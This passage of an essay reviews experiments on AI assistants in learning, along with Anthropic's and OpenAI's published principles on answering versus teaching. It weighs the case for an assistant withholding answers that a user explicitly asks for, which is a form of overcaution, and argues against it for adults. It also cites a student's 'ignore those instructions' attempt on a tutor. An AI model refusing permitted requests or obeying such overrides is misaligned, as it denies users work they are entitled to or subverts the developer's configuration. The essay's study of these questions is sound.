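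Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant did little harm because people had to ask for the answer. Fewer than 40% of those with only the assistant ever asked. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, where GPT-5 had every solution ready, 61% of people said they had used it mainly for answers. This comparison is suggestive, but Maier and colleagues did not test an assistant that gave answers without being asked, so their experiment can't show how much having to ask mattered.

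The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit of asking for full answers. About 38% of people in the feedback group asked for at least one full answer, almost the same as the 39% with only the assistant. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it.

Points had no clear effect on requests for full answers or on test scores, but they made people use the assistant less overall, even though asking for guidance carried no penalty. When people in the points group asked for help, they wanted the full answer on 63% of those problems, compared with 51% in the feedback group. The points may have made the assistant seem like something to avoid, without helping people see which kind of help was useful. Real money might have had a different effect.

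People who received feedback were no better at predicting their test scores or at telling which of their answers were right. A reminder of this kind can therefore change how learners practise without helping them judge what they have learned. Nobody tested the participants days later, and the experiment can't show which part of the feedback mattered.

Maier and colleagues suggest adding similar feedback to general assistants. In their example, an assistant tells a student that it has solved five integration-by-parts problems for her in a week and chosen which factor to differentiate each time, then offers her some problems on that step. This would give her a specific weakness to work on, but the assistant would need a record of her earlier chats, which she might not want it to keep.

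### Asking learners to explain, compare or try

In other designs, the learner has to do something before the conversation moves on. Eleftheriou and colleagues compared three of them in a web application called Deep3, which ran on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they randomly assigned 85 young adults in Europe to one of the three designs or to a plain version of the assistant. In the first design, people had to explain each reply in their own words. The second challenged them with counterarguments and common misconceptions. The third gave hints and held back the solution until they had made an attempt.

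Participants had 6 to 8 minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. They could stop early, so study time varied. After each task, they rated their understanding out of five and answered an open-ended question, and a researcher marked their answer.

People with the plain assistant rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but scored the lowest of the four groups on both tasks, with 1.90 out of 3 on the concept and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. Those who had to explain the assistant's replies rated their understanding at 4.32 and scored 2.36 on the concept. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining brought people's confidence closer to their knowledge.

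The data don't fully support that conclusion. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the design with hints clearly beat the plain assistant, and only on the puzzle, where marks were about 45% higher. The groups' marks on the concept did not differ reliably. Self-ratings differed by only a third of a point, and because they were out of five while marks were out of three, it is hard to say how overconfident anyone was.

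The comparison also favoured the new designs because they gave shorter replies than the plain assistant and offered summaries and quizzes that it lacked. The researchers recruited partly through personal networks and watched participants' screens, which may have made people try harder. The experiment had no group without AI.

In Deep3, participants in the counterargument group saw about 2.5 optional quizzes per task and answered about 0.8. They reported low frustration, and Eleftheriou and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they could skip questions. Making such questions compulsory may make the students who stay think more but drive others away. Some participants in the explaining group didn't realise that the request to explain was meant for them and thought it was part of the reply.

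A developer or teacher can also train the learner instead of changing the assistant. *Beyond Access*, published in June 2026, tested this in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. All the students practised for a week. One group then continued without AI, another used GPT-4o mini freely, and a third used it with a set of rules. The rules were to ask for reasoning before answers, request one hint at a time and verify the model's answers. Students took the quizzes and the final exam unaided, with the exam two weeks after the last quiz.

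The researchers balanced the groups by hand using the first week's scores, so assignment was not random. They also moved four students between the two AI groups because their chats looked more like the other group's. Although they did this before seeing the results, the "guided" group still consists of students who followed the rules, and who may be more diligent. Only 37 of the 50 assigned students stayed in the analysis.

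| Group | Fourth quiz | Final exam | Self-rating minus quiz score, fourth topic | Self-rating minus exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 56 | +17 | +8 |
| AI without rules | 57 | 56 | −14 | −8 |
| AI with rules | 73 | 70 | −1 | +4 |

Students who followed the rules had the highest average on every quiz after the first week, but their lead was clear only on the fourth quiz, and only over the no-AI group. Their lead in the final exam could be due to chance. They reported practising for 87 minutes on average, compared with 101 for students without AI and 72 for those with unrestricted AI, so they did not do better simply by working longer.

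The last two columns show calibration, with positive numbers for overconfidence. Students using AI without rules tended to underestimate themselves, whereas Deep3's plain assistant seemed to produce overconfidence. Judging from the table, they rated their grasp of the fourth topic at about 42 out of 100, while those without AI gave themselves about 67. Perhaps students who had relied on the model during practice realised it and marked themselves down. Each group had about a dozen students, and the gaps varied a good deal from topic to topic. The researchers call these results exploratory, and they are too weak to show that rules improve calibration.

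### Answering as asked or teaching

If the statistics student pastes in an exercise and types "solve this", the assistant can solve it or ask what she has tried. Anthropic and OpenAI have published principles relevant to this choice.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that sets out how the model should act and why. The constitution says Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

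OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, puts a developer's instructions above a user's. In one example, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but withholds the full answer, and a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep tutoring. A school can therefore choose a tutor that keeps teaching even when a student asks for the answer. A student using ordinary ChatGPT has no such developer in the conversation, so her own request carries more weight.

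Neither document settles how an assistant should respond to "solve this". A textbook exercise suggests that the sender is a student who wants to learn, but the message doesn't state that goal. The sender could also be a teacher writing an answer key, a parent checking homework, or a student who has finished the problem and wants to compare answers. An assistant that treats them all as learners wastes the time of people who need only the answer. For the same reason, Maier and colleagues think an assistant should just complete tasks such as drafting an email or filling in a tax return.

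The main reason to answer is respect for the user's choice. An adult student may have decided to spend her evening on another course, and an assistant knows very little about her life. Withholding answers can also backfire. Maier and colleagues cite research in which it discouraged weaker students and made them depend on the system more. They also cite a study by Kapoor and colleagues in which students got around the limits when they also had access to an unrestricted assistant.

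The argument for teaching is that people can't weigh a harm they don't notice, and the Turkish students who practised with plain GPT-4 didn't notice that their learning had suffered. Many of the physics students in O'Brien and colleagues' survey also thought they got solutions from AI too often. If they meant it, an assistant that always complies will sometimes fulfil requests they would, on reflection, consider mistakes.

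This argument is a stronger reason to tell people what they lose by getting an answer than to refuse to give one. The version of GPT-4 that gave Turkish students hints prevented the loss but produced no gain over books, so the benefit of withholding answers is not large or consistent enough to override an adult's explicit request. Maier and colleagues propose that when someone pastes in a homework problem, the assistant should explain the relevant idea, then ask whether they want to apply it themselves or see the complete solution. This adds one message for a parent checking homework and requires a student who wants the answer to say so.

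Weaker learners have the most to lose, whether an assistant always gives full answers or refuses to. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who felt less confident about fractions asked for full answers more often and did worse on the test. Always answering lets them avoid the practice they need, while refusing may drive them away. Giving people feedback on their own requests avoided both problems. The researchers found no sign that this feedback helped confident people more than unconfident ones, although an experiment of this size could easily miss such a difference.

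Children and courses are simpler cases because someone else is already responsible for the learning. A parent can reasonably turn on study mode during a 14-year-old's homework hours, and a tutor built for a single course can work from the teacher's solutions and withhold what the teacher wants students to work out. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which a tutor that followed good teaching practice outperformed an active-learning class. When someone uses a general assistant for self-directed study, there is no teacher to set those limits.
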